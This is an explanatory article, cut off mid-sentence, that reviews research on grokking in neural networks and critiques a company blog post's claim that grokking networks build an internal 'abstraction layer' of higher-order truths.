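# Does grokking show a neural network building an internal abstraction layer of higher-order truths?

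## What is grokking, and what must an explanation of it account for?

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training. A network first fits its training data almost perfectly but gets most answers wrong on data it was not trained on. Much later, and often abruptly, it begins to get those answers right too. Most of what researchers know about grokking comes from small networks trained on small artificial tasks, especially arithmetic.

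Researchers have proposed many explanations for grokking. A company blog post of March 2025 attributes it to an "abstraction layer" of "higher order truths" that the network builds over its training data. To compare that explanation with the others, we first need to know what happens in a grokking run and which parts of it recur reliably enough to need explaining.

### The founding experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) had presented an earlier version under the same title at a workshop, which is why some papers date the discovery to 2021. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the discovery was partly luck, because a member of the team, then at OpenAI, went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The word comes from a 1961 novel by Robert Heinlein, where it means understanding something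 so deeply that one almost merges with it, as Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* explains.

The task was to fill in tables. One table was for addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. After 96 the count returns to 0, so 60 + 50 gives 13. With 97 choices for each of the two numbers, the table has 9,409 cells. Power and colleagues picked some cells of each table at random and gave the network those cells with their answers as the training set. They used the remaining cells, the test set (which they call the validation set), only to check the network's answers. They also replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol. The symbols themselves don't show that 5 and 6 are related, so the network can learn the numbers' properties only from how the symbols combine in the training cells.

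A network could get every training cell right by memorizing each answer, but that would do little for the test cells, where random guessing is right about once in 97 tries. When a model does well on its training data but badly on other data, practitioners call it overfitting and usually stop training.

### How the training works

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Power and colleagues used a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. For each pair of symbols, the network scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. Each possible answer is a category, so addition modulo 97 has 97 categories.

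Training starts from random weights. At every step a program computes the loss, a number that is near zero when the network gives the right answers almost all the probability and large when it gives them little. The program then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent. Many runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. For a single weight *w* the whole update is

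*w* ← *w* − η · (slope of the loss with respect to *w*) − η · λ · *w*

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and λ the strength of the decay. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss drifts towards zero.

Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss. It is the share of cells on which the top-scoring answer is right, so the right answer's score can rise for a long time without changing accuracy until it overtakes the others. This may explain some of the abruptness of grokking.

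### What the runs look like

The best-known grokking curve comes from a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so over that period the network was growing more confident in wrong answers.

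Power and colleagues chose extreme settings for this run to show how late the improvement can begin. They trained without weight decay for up to a million steps, whereas most of their experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps.

Manir and Rupa (2026) give a more ordinary example, for addition itself, in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (a plain stack of layers, simpler than a transformer), on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, or 1,882 cells. It got the whole training set right by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the test set at step 33,000. In between, its test accuracy stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps. Manir and Rupa call that near chance, but chance is about 1%. The 20% probably comes from mirror images of training cells, which make up about a fifth of the test set. The MLP adds together the vectors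 that stand for the two numbers, so it gives the same answer for 5 + 30 as for 30 + 5. If that is the source, memorising alone explains the whole plateau.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the input pairs for addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

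### Representations, and models that have none of their own

A network computes with numbers, so it first turns each symbol into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, each of the 113 number symbols gets a list of 128 numbers. These entries are weights, so they start out random and change during training. More generally, a representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for an input at some point inside the network. Power and colleagues plotted the learned vectors for the answers to modular addition. In some networks, the plots clearly showed the circular order of the numbers, more so after training with weight decay.

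Some models never form new representations. A linear model, for example, computes a weighted sum of features φ that its designer fixed beforehand, θ₁φ₁(*x*) + … + θₘφₘ(*x*), and training adjusts only the weights θ. Its behavior therefore never depends on learning new features. It can sort examples into two categories without error only if the categories are linearly separable in the fixed features, meaning that a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates all of one category from all of the other. For example, no straight line separates two diagonally opposite corners of a square from the other two, so those pairs are not linearly separable.

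### Definitions

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) define grokking in *Grokking Explained*, remarking that for some years the literature had described it without defining it. Their definition uses the time α₀ by which training performance has settled, and a band around the level at which it settled. Grokking has occurred if test performance stays below a ceiling far under that band up to α₀, is inside the band at some later time α₁, and then remains there for much longer than the time from α₀ to α₁. The distance between the ceiling and the lower edge of the band measures the amount of grokking.

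The condition about staying in the band is stricter than common practice. The famous division run came close to perfect test accuracy only near the end of its million steps, so it ended too soon to satisfy the definition. The definition is loose in other ways. It sets no minimum for how long the rise in test performance is delayed or how steep it is, so a test curve that starts to climb gently as soon as training performance settles would count.

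Other researchers measure the delay directly. Manir and Rupa count the steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, use loss instead of accuracy. Their *t*₁ is the last step at which the training loss is still above a small threshold ε, *t*₂ is the first step at which the loss on new data falls below a constant *c*, and the grokking time is *t*₂ − *t*₁. These two measures can differ for the same run.

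Researchers use the term even more loosely. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that the original definition "is not strict". They say researchers consider a run more grokking-like when the delay between good training and good test performance is longer, when training performance is near perfect rather than just stuck at some level, and when test performance rises more abruptly. In all these uses, test performance comes close to the training level only long after training performance has converged.

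### The facts to be explained

The delay is the most striking of them. Test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted its training data. In the MLP run on addition, the network took 33 times as many steps to reach high accuracy on the test set as on the training set, and in the division run it took about a thousand times as many.

The other main fact is the jump, the steep rise in accuracy that ends the wait. It looks steep partly because researchers usually plot these curves with a logarithmic time axis, on which each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. The division run's rise looks almost vertical on such an axis, but the climb from the first clear signs of improvement to near-perfect accuracy may have taken as many as 900,000 of its million steps.

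The length of the delay also depends on the training settings, and an explanation of grokking that got this dependence wrong would be of little use, even if it explained the delay correctly.

**Amount of data.** Power and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affects the delay, using the table for composing rearrangements of five objects. With 25 to 30% of the table as training data, removing one percentage point raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Compounded over five points, that makes the time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed and, if anything, fell. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together and the delay disappears. On some tables, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorised the training data but never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95%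 of the cells.

Manir and Rupa varied the weight decay coefficient λ for a four-layer MLP trained on addition modulo 97, with three runs at each value and a limit of 400,000 steps.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none: fitted the training set only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
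| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | none: did not fit the training set in 60,000 steps |

Raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cuts the delay by a factor of nearly nine. That is close to the inverse proportion that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* with a different set-up, where a small "student" network learned to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network. The time their student took to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay. Manir and Rupa's transformer runs are less consistent, with mean delays of 35,333 steps at λ = 0.5, 65,333 at 2 and 24,000 at 5. But there were three runs per value and the spread was wide, so the order is weak evidence.

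Results on whether grokking needs weight decay differ by set-up. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, the general name for weight decay and similar pressures towards simple solutions. But in Power and colleagues' division run, the network grokked without weight decay. In the mathematical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), weight decay changes the delay and the achievable accuracy but does not determine whether grokking occurs. An explanation must therefore allow for grokking without weight decay.

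**Initialisation scale** is the factor by which an experimenter multiplies the standard random starting weights. Liu and colleagues started their student network at twice the standard scale and saw no generalisation without weight decay, late generalisation with a little, and earlier generalisation with a lot. At half the standard scale, the student generalised quickly in all three conditions. A network with standard starting weights does not grok on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training images. With film reviews and a scale of 6, a network fitted its 1,000 training examples within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, though the improvement was less sharp than on arithmetic. Networks grok arithmetic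 tasks from standard starting weights, and an explanation of grokking must also account for this difference.

Chance also affects when a network groks. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer MLP five times, changing only the random seed. Three runs grokked after delays of 20,000 to 32,000 steps, one took 210,000, and one had not grokked when they stopped it at 400,000.

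## What does the abstraction-layer claim say, and how is it argued?

In *Defining T-Schemas via the Parametric Encoding of Second Order Languages in AI Models*, Jen D. (2025) argued that a network that groks has built an abstraction layer for higher-order truths. Jen D. is Chief AI Engineer at the company KIP. The post appeared on 19 March 2025 on the blog of Superior Agents, a framework for self-improving AI agents that KIP's staff promote there. Jen D. summarises other people's research and reports no new experiments. The post ends with a product plan to train models on data the agents produce, in the hope that grokking will let those models discover new knowledge and eventually lead to super-intelligence.

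A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but this argument moves from fairly modest findings to a very strong conclusion in a few paragraphs, so it's worth going through slowly.

### From arithmetic to an abstraction layer

The argument starts from the logician Alfred Tarski's Undefinability Theorem. Jen D. takes this to mean that nobody can effectively check whether a statement in a formal language is true using only the tools of that language. A language model that works at a single level of abstraction can therefore treat 1 + 1 = 328 as improbable, but can't rule it out. Developers have responded with bigger models, more data and standard tests. Jen D. thinks this approach has a ceiling, because if people write both the training material and the tests, a model is unlikely to become much more intelligent than the most intelligent people. Emir A. and Jen D. make the same point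 in another post on the blog, and add that a strategy better than human reasoning would probably count as a mistake under existing evaluations.

Jen D. sees two ways around the problem. One is to test ideas against the world. Someone who can't prove that 1 + 1 = 2 can still hold up two fingers, and an AI agent could act and then check a quantity outside its control, such as the money in a crypto wallet. The other is to build a metalanguage, a higher-order language for talking about lower-order statements. Jen D.'s example is Newton, who found a few formulas that covered all the recorded motions of the planets. If the formulas put Mercury 36 million miles from the sun and a new observation puts it at 24 million, the observation is probably wrong, because every earlier observation supports the formulas. Jen D. calls such a summary a "T-schema", again borrowing from Tarski, and defines it as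 "an inductive abstraction of truth" for testing lower-order statements.

The central suggestion is that networks do something like this when they grok, and Jen D. first cites two findings to support it. In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) split the changes in a network's weights into fast and slow components, and made networks grok much sooner by amplifying the slow ones. Jen D. concludes that a fast process memorises and a slow one generalises, but Lee and colleagues introduce that link as an assumption. The second finding comes from Carvalho and colleagues, whom Jen D. calls "a research team in Brazil". In Jen D.'s summary, they drastically reduced generalisation by removing a known cluster of training data, and restored it by adding just a few examples from that cluster.

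Jen D. infers from these results that a grokking network encodes the relations between groups of data in the same weights that already hold the memorised answers. The Substack version of the post compares this to steganography, hiding one message inside another. Jen D. thinks the delay is so long because the weights have to change delicately, or the network would forget its training data.

Jen D. then says that the network is "obliged to develop an internal metalanguage", in which it evaluates the "truthiness" of a statement by comparing it with an abstraction of similar statements. In a picture that combines a cat with flowers, for example, if every flower in the cat's eyes is blue or purple, a suggested yellow one will look wrong and the network will check it. On this account, a grokked network averages the nearest examples it has memorised and also compares its likely answer with its abstraction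 of the answers in that category. Jen D. thinks this explains the jump, which the Substack version calls "otherwise inexplicable".

The last piece of evidence is about rank, the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, for instance, is the product of a 100-by-5 matrix and a 5-by-100 one, so 1,000 numbers determine all 10,000 of its entries. Yunis and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that networks begin to generalise at about the time their weights reach a low-rank solution. Jen D. takes this to mean that the network performs better while encoding fewer features, and concludes that the "only possible explanation" is that the network has built itself an "abstraction layer" where it can "talk to itself about higher order truths". Superior Agents' product documentation, *Intelligence Generalization*,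 repeats most of the argument but leaves out the evidence about rank and this conclusion.

In the post, Jen D. writes that one team beat GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 with what looks, on the company's site, like a "grokked GPT3". This could mislead a reader, because the 3 is a footnote mark and not part of a model's name. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and compared it with the two commercial models on one reasoning task. Jen D. concedes in the footnote that nobody has systematically applied grokking to large models, because of the cost and the risk.

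Jen D. also describes grokking a little differently from most researchers, saying that test performance improves, gets worse, and then suddenly improves again. Test loss can behave like that, but test accuracy often stays low until the jump. The Substack version defines training loss as the number of questions the network gets wrong. That is a measure of accuracy, so the definition blurs a distinction that matters for explaining the jump.

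### Four claims in one

Jen D. writes as if the network had intentions, saying that it "attempts" to define truth, adjusts its weights "carefully", and talks to itself. But gradient descent only lowers the loss. To test the thesis, we need to restate it as four claims about things a researcher could measure.

The relation claim, the least ambitious, is that a network that groks comes to represent how its training categories relate to one another. In addition modulo 97, for instance, one such relation is that 96 and 0 are neighbours. If the claim is right, the internal vectors of a grokked network should reflect these relations much more strongly than those of a network that has only memorised. Damaging that structure should also lower test accuracy. This matters because a pattern could appear in a plot even if the network doesn't use it. Networks that grok without any such structure would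 count against the claim, at least as a general account of grokking.

Jen D. isn't quite consistent about what the network represents, describing it as "relationships between groups of data" in one paragraph and as an abstraction of answers "within that category" in another. A network could have a good summary of what roses look like without representing how roses relate to tulips, so evidence of abstraction within a category isn't necessarily evidence that the network represents relationships between groups.

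The cause claim adds that the network's forming this representation produces the delay and the jump. The representation should then develop during the delay and be nearly complete when test accuracy rises. That timing would be weak evidence on its own, because something else, such as weight decay, might cause both the representation and the jump. Interventions would give stronger evidence. If the claim is right, a network that starts with the right representation should show little delay, and one that can't form it should never make the jump. It would count against the claim if a network's representation was complete long before the jump, or if a model that can't learn new features still showed the usual delay and jump.

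Jen D. explains the delay more specifically by saying that the weights change "carefully". This can fairly be read as saying that any change that spoils a memorised answer raises the training loss, so gradient descent tends to reverse it, and only harmless changes accumulate. On this account, more training data should by itself lengthen the delay, because there are more answers to preserve, but Power and colleagues found that more data shortens it. A defender would have to add that more data also makes the relations easier to find, and that this effect is larger. Jen D. doesn't discuss weight decay or the scale of the starting weights, so it's unclear what the account predicts about them.

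The checking claim has two parts. The first is that the new representation lies over the memorised answers in the same weights. If so, the memorised answers should survive grokking, and disabling the general structure should leave a network that still does well on its training examples but badly on everything else. The second is that the network checks its answers against the representation. This requires the network to produce a candidate answer and then, in a later step, change it if it conflicts with the representation. Disabling that later step should let more wrong candidates through. The claim fails if the network loses its memorised answers as it groks, or if it computes each answer directly from a rule, with no candidate to check. High test accuracy can't settle the question, because a system can produce correct answers without checking them, as a pocket calculator does.

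The truth claim is that the network's representations amount to higher-order truths, in a sense taken from Tarski. A metalanguage, for Tarski, is a language in which one can describe the sentences of another language and state which of them are true. So the network would need to represent whether an answer is correct, in addition to having the structure that produces the answer. A researcher could look for an internal signal that separates correct from incorrect statements, then check whether it tracks correctness or only agreement with the training data.

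Suppose someone trained a network on an addition table in which every sum was one too large. If the network grokked the table as usual and its internal signal marked the false sums as correct, the signal would represent consistency with the data, which would count against the truth claim in the ordinary sense of "truth". But Jen D. titles this part of the argument "Truth Through Consensus", so a defender might accept the result and say that consistency was the kind of truth meant. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "truth", which no experiment will settle.

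The cause, checking and truth claims all depend on the relation claim, because a representation must exist before it can do any of these things, but none of them follows from it. A network could, for example, arrange its 97 numbers in a circle early in training, while large memorising weights still dominate its output. Weight decay would then slowly shrink those weights until the circle determined the answers and test accuracy jumped. By then the memorised answers would be gone, the network would compute each sum directly, and nothing inside it would represent whether a sum is correct. The relation claim would be true and the other three false. If the circle formed slowly and set the time of the jump, the cause claim would also be true, but the checking and truth claims would still be false.

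The same imagined network shows a gap in the argument. Jen D. says that a network that encodes relations is "obliged" to develop a metalanguage, but this one encodes relations and has no metalanguage.

### The only possible explanation

The post's last step has a respectable form. Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, defends "inference to the only explanation", in which scientists accept a hypothesis because they have ruled out its rivals. He rejects the more familiar inference to the best explanation, in which they accept it because it would explain the facts better than its rivals if it were true. Bird (2010), in *Eliminative Abduction*, sets out the premises of the version that Woodward defends:

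1. The fact in question has an explanation.
2. The hypotheses *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ are the only ones that could explain it.
3. The evidence has falsified all of them except *h*ₙ.

If all three premises are true, *h*ₙ must be the explanation.

Jen D. argues from the observation that test performance rises as the rank of the weights falls. It's reasonable to assume that this has some explanation, but Jen D. considers only one, an abstraction layer, and gives no evidence against alternatives. A single other explanation that fits the same facts without an abstraction layer is enough to defeat the inference.

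Bertolotti and Cazzola, in *A Survey on Grokking*, mention "numerous theories" of grokking. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, lists explanations based on weight decay, changes of learning regime, the formation of circuits, phase transitions and the behaviour of the optimiser, among others. Amir also constructs a mathematical example in which the delay can be arbitrarily long and the jump arbitrarily sharp, although the model's features never change. The research that Jen D. cites also contains alternative explanations. Carvalho and colleagues attribute grokking to a mismatch between the training and test data, and Yunis and colleagues say weight decay is crucial in lowering the rank.

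However, Woodward restricts the inference to competing explanations, and some on such a list may be compatible with Jen D.'s. For example, a defender could say that the "generalizing circuit" Wang and colleagues describe forming during grokking is the abstraction layer under another name. One explanation that would compete is that weight decay both lowers the rank and removes the memorised answers, leaving the network with no memorised answers to check and no mechanism for checking them.

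It would also be unfair to demand that Jen D. rule out every conceivable alternative. Bird argues that people can know they have found the only explanation without having considered remote possibilities. But the alternative explanations in the published literature are not remote, and some of them appear in the papers the post relies on.

Even if the inference fails, its conclusion could be true, and the same evidence might still support a weaker claim. Bird's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s who wanted to know why many more women died of childbed fever in one maternity ward than in another. The death rates were 9.92% and 3.88% from 1841 to 1846. Medical students worked in the deadlier ward, and after Semmelweis made them wash their hands in chlorinated water, the rates for 1847 to 1858 were 3.57% and 3.05%. Bird thinks this established that the students' hands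 carried something that caused the difference. It did not establish Semmelweis's more specific hypothesis that the cause was matter from corpses, which Bird describes as strictly false. Similarly, evidence could show conclusively that grokked networks contain some simple, general structure without showing whether they check their answers or represent truths.

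## What does removing a category from the training data show?

Of the findings that Jen D. cites, a Brazilian experiment by Carvalho and colleagues comes closest to testing the relation claim. If a network generalises by learning how groups of data relate to one another, removing a group should make it generalise less well. The researchers tested this on two artificial datasets and got opposite results, but Jen D. mentions only the one that supports the claim.

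The experiments removed only subclasses, which are distinct groups of examples within a category, and never a whole category. For example, if "flower" were a category with roses and tulips as subclasses, the experiment would train the network without tulips and then test whether it classified them as flowers.

### Two datasets made from nine-digit codes

Carvalho and colleagues generated their data, so they could set exactly how close the groups lie to one another. Each example is a list of 117 numbers, or a point in 117-dimensional space. Each subclass is a cloud of points with a normal (Gaussian) distribution around a centre.

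A nine-digit binary code sets the centre of each cloud. Each digit controls its own block of 13 numbers (9 × 13 = 117). A block has one centre for the digit 0 and another for the digit 1, and these are a distance of 1 apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the centres of two clouds is therefore the number of digits in which their codes differ. Each dataset uses a few of the 512 possible codes.

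The equidistant dataset has four categories with two subclasses each. Any two of the eight subclass codes differ in exactly two digits, as codes containing a single 1 do (000000001, 000000010 and so on). A subclass is therefore no closer to its partner in the same category than to the six subclasses in the other categories.

In the grouped dataset, which Carvalho and colleagues call "equivariant", the subclasses of a category lie near each other. They started from four central codes (63, 240, 323 and 396 in decimal), any two of which differ in six binary digits. Each category has ten subclasses, which are one central code and the nine codes that differ from it in one digit. Subclasses of the same category differ in at most two digits, while subclasses of different categories differ in at least four, because changing one digit in each of two central codes can reduce the difference of six by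 at most two.

The paper also defines this dataset with an inequality, but the inequality is almost certainly misprinted. It makes distances within a category larger than distances between categories, which contradicts both the sentence before it and the construction in the appendix.

To thin out some subclasses without changing the size of the training set, Carvalho and colleagues used a fraction *f*, which is roughly the size of a thinned subclass relative to a full one. If they keep *N* examples in total, thin *a* subclasses and leave *b* alone, the numbers of examples are

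thinned subclass: *fN* / (*fa* + *b*), rounded up

full subclass: *N* / (*fa* + *b*), rounded down

The paper's sample calculation keeps 2,000 examples from a dataset with eight subclasses and thins one subclass in each of the four categories, with *f* = 0.2. The denominator is 0.2 × 4 + 4 = 4.8. Each thinned subclass gets 400 / 4.8 = 83.3 examples, rounded up to 84, and each full one gets 2,000 / 4.8 = 416.7, rounded down to 416. At *f* = 1, all eight subclasses would have 250 examples. At *f* = 0, the four full subclasses would have 500 each and the other four would have none.

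All the reported runs used a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.0001 and starting weights 8 times the standard scale. The test set had 10,000 examples, and the published curves combine ten runs.

### Opposite results

On the equidistant dataset, completely removing a subclass left test accuracy on a plateau. The networks grokked with *f* = 0.2, the same number of training examples and the same limit on training time. Carvalho and colleagues say that even *f* = 0.01 was enough. If they thinned one subclass per category in a training set of 4,000, that means 10 examples of each rare subclass and 990 of each common one.

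On the grouped dataset, the networks grokked even when some subclasses were absent from the training data. Carvalho and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the closeness of the subclasses within each category.

The post's summary is accurate only for the equidistant dataset. It is odd that the post omits the result on the grouped dataset, because that result seems to support the thesis better. There the networks seem to have handled a group that was absent from training by using its relation to groups that were included.

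### The explanation from distribution shift

Carvalho and colleagues think grokking is caused by distribution shift, a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the test data, rather than by an abstraction layer. On their account, a network fits the few examples of a rare subclass along with everything else, so those examples hardly affect training. Their effect on test performance appears only after training has converged and weight decay has led the network to a sparser internal representation. Presumably the network at first gets the rare training examples right but not similar unseen ones.

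They use the same idea to explain why grokking is more common with little data. A small training sample is likely to differ from the test set by chance, and in their account this distribution shift causes grokking.

This part of the account is hard to test. Carvalho and colleagues also trained networks on balanced samples, in which the subclasses have the same proportions as in the test set, and those networks grokked too, at least when the sample was small. (According to the text, grokking occurred only in small samples, but according to a figure caption, it occurred at every size and grew stronger as the samples shrank.) The only shift left in a balanced sample is the chance difference between one finite sample and another. Every training set has some of that, so an explanation that counts it as a shift doesn't rule out much.

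The connection Jen D. draws between grokking and relations does have a basis in the work of Carvalho and colleagues. They write that a weak training signal can make up for sparse data by "leveraging relationships among subclasses", and that relational structure in the data plays a critical role in late generalisation. They also suggest using knowledge of how categories are related to decide when to stop training. But the relations they describe are in the data, and they don't claim that the network builds a separate layer to represent them. They credit part of their idea to earlier work on grokking in linear models, which learn no new features.

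### Where the missing subclass lies

The grouped dataset would support the relation claim if a network could place the missing subclass only by working out how the groups are related. To check this from the codes, suppose that code 62 (000111110) is missing from the category built around 63. The table compares it with all four categories. The last column gives the squared distance from the centre of the missing subclass's cloud to the average of each category's training examples, assuming equal numbers from every remaining subclass.

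| Central code | In binary | Digits in which it differs from 62 | Same, for the category's nearest remaining subclass | Squared distance from 62 to the category's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 000111111 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 240 | 011110000 | 5 | 4 | 4.09 |
| 323 | 101000011 | 7 | 6 | 5.69 |
| 396 | 110001100 | 5 | 4 | 4.09 |

A simple rule that gives each new point the category of the nearest known centre puts the missing cloud's centre in the right category by a wide margin. This holds whichever single subclass is missing from a category, because some remaining subclass of the same category differs from it in one digit, while every subclass of another category differs in at least four.

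Comparing the new point with the four category averages also works, and that rule is linear. A point *x* is closer to the average *a* than to the average *b* when

|*x* − *a*|² < |*x* − *b*|², which simplifies to 2*x* · (*a* − *b*) > |*a*|² − |*b*|²

The left side is a weighted sum of the 117 raw inputs and the right side is a fixed number, so a model could place the missing subclass without learned features or a metalanguage. Carvalho and colleagues don't state how widely the points scatter around their centres, so we can't calculate how many points the rule would misclassify. But they designed both datasets to be linearly separable, which suggests the scatter is small compared with the gaps between categories.

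The equidistant dataset is the reverse case. Suppose 000000001 and 000000010 make up one category and the second is missing. Its squared distance to each of the other seven subclasses is 2, so the nearest-centre rule produces a seven-way tie, and only one of the seven is in the right category. The rule based on averages does worse, because it always picks a wrong category. The average of a category with both its subclasses is at a squared distance of 1.5 from the missing centre, while the missing subclass's own partner is at 2.

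The two partners share only a label, and the training data never pairs that label with the missing cloud. If one of the eight subclasses is missing, the labels for an eighth of the test set can't be inferred from the training data. If one is missing from each category, as in the worked example of the formula, the same is true of half the test set. Grokking requires test performance to come close to the training level, which can then happen only by luck. Restoring a few examples gives the network direct evidence of where the missing cloud lies and which category it belongs to.

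There may be an exception if only one subclass was missing. A learner could then use the fact that each of the other three categories had two clouds to guess that an unfamiliar cloud belonged to the category with only one. That guess would rest on a pattern in the categories themselves, which is fairly close to what the post means by a higher-order abstraction. The networks stayed on their plateau, so they evidently didn't use this pattern. But the clue didn't exist if Carvalho and colleagues removed one subclass from every category, and their description of the results doesn't make clear whether they did.

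So the post's evidence that networks learn relations comes from the dataset whose inputs contain no relation between the partners. The grouped dataset does contain such relations, but they are there before training begins, so a network could answer correctly by treating nearby points alike, as most networks tend to do. Tables of modular arithmetic are a much better test, because their symbols are arbitrary and give a network no such similarity to use at the start.

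### Accuracy is all the study measured

The relation claim is about what happens inside a network, but Carvalho and colleagues tracked performance on the training and test sets and did not examine internal representations. For future work, they plan to inspect how the weights change between memorising and generalising and to develop measures of how organised the internal representations are.

The accuracy figures cover the whole test set, so they don't isolate performance on the missing subclasses. The grouped dataset has 40 subclasses, and the paper doesn't state how many were missing from the runs at *f* = 0. If it was one per category, the missing subclasses make up a tenth of the test set, and a network could reach 90% while getting all of them wrong. The late rise might then come largely from better answers about subclasses the network had trained on. The nearest-centre calculation makes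 it likely that the networks placed the missing subclasses correctly, but separate accuracies for each subclass would have shown whether they did. Carvalho and colleagues remark in their introduction that overall test performance can improve a lot while performance on particular subcategories stays poor.

It's also doubtful that much grokking happened on the grouped dataset. Carvalho and colleagues say that test accuracy at *f* = 0.2 started very high, and that the graphs with and without the missing samples look similar. But they define grokking as requiring test performance to start far below the level it later reaches. A small late improvement from a high starting point fits this definition poorly, and is much weaker than the rise from near chance to near perfect in the arithmetic experiments.

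### The enlarged starting weights

The strangest choice in the study is the initialisation scale of 8. Liu and colleagues had already shown that enlarging the starting weights can by itself make a network grok on data where it otherwise wouldn't. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a broad class of networks. With very large starting weights and a small but non-zero weight decay, a network first fits the training data with a solution that stays tied to its starting weights. It then changes abruptly to a different solution, at a time of about (1/λ) · log α, where α is the initialisation scale and λ the weight decay. If only the later solution generalises, the network groks. One of the paper's examples uses linearly separable data, and both of Carvalho and colleagues' datasets are also linearly separable.

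Carvalho and colleagues argue that large starting weights amplify grokking but don't cause it, and that distribution shift alone can induce it. Their comparison between *f* = 0 and *f* = 0.2 is fair, since both conditions used the same starting weights, and it shows that the missing examples determine whether a network ever reaches high test accuracy. But it doesn't show why high accuracy comes late, because every run they report used starting weights at the scale of 8. They would need to thin the same subclasses in networks with standard starting weights and see whether the delay remained.

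It is also unclear whether weight decay had the effect Carvalho and colleagues describe. Under the update rule given earlier in this reference, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001 shrink each weight by one part in ten million per step. At that rate, decay alone would take about 21 million steps to undo an eightfold enlargement, while the division run lasted one million. Carvalho and colleagues don't name their optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes, and some common optimisers apply decay much more strongly once the training loss is near zero. Weight decay may therefore have had the effect, but they report no measurement of the weights that would confirm it.

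The combined curves are also a poor guide to how steep the rise is in each network, because the time of grokking varies with the random seed. An average over ten networks can rise gradually even if every individual curve jumps.

### Missing results and later work

In the introduction, Carvalho and colleagues mention two further sets of results that the paper doesn't contain. They say they divided the MNIST images of each digit into clusters and sampled the clusters unevenly, and that a two-layer transformer behaved much like the MLP. The appendix that should hold the transformer results describes only how to construct the datasets. As of February 2026, the preprint's submission record listed only one version, dated 3 February 2025, so the claims that the effect extends to real images and doesn't depend on the type of network remain without published evidence.

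The study also seems to have had no independent replication or detailed reply. In their June 2026 survey, Bertolotti and Cazzola mention it in one line, as a report of grokking on "custom datasets". They discuss eleven proposed mechanisms, none of which is distribution shift, and name weight decay, initialisation scale and the proportion of training data as the main influences on the delay. They also list other researchers' finding that the selection of training data can lengthen the delay, which is loosely similar to Carvalho and colleagues' idea.

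*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also studies grokking under distribution shift, using two networks trained on different distributions. The first, a one-layer transformer, grokked on its distribution and then served as a teacher. The second learned from the teacher's outputs on the other distribution, and grokked with less data than it needed when it trained from scratch. This suggests that a grokked network has learned something that helps on another distribution, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when a subclass is missing from the training data.

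Researchers can measure the inside of a network during grokking, even when it is trained on images. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* reports that late generalisation in image classifiers coincided with a rapid rise in manifold capacity, a measure of how easily flat boundaries can separate the groups of internal vectors that stand for different categories. The sharp rise did not appear when generalisation came without a delay. Carvalho and colleagues' two datasets would suit this measurement well, because the distances between the groups in the raw inputs are known exactly, so a researcher could see whether training adds to that separation.

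## Do networks that grok come to represent how their categories are related?

Modular arithmetic provides the best evidence that networks that grok come to represent how their categories are related. The symbols are arbitrary, but researchers know in advance how the possible answers are related, and they have worked out in detail what some of the networks compute.

### Sums that share an answer

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studied a simplified model that learns ordinary addition. The model gives each number from 0 to 9 a learned vector, adds the vectors of the two numbers, and passes the result to an MLP decoder that turns it into an answer. Since 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as the same sum, there are 55 sums to learn.

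Suppose the model has learned that 6 + 8 = 14 and now has to answer 5 + 9. If E(5) + E(9) equals E(6) + E(8), the decoder receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same, correct answer. The general condition is

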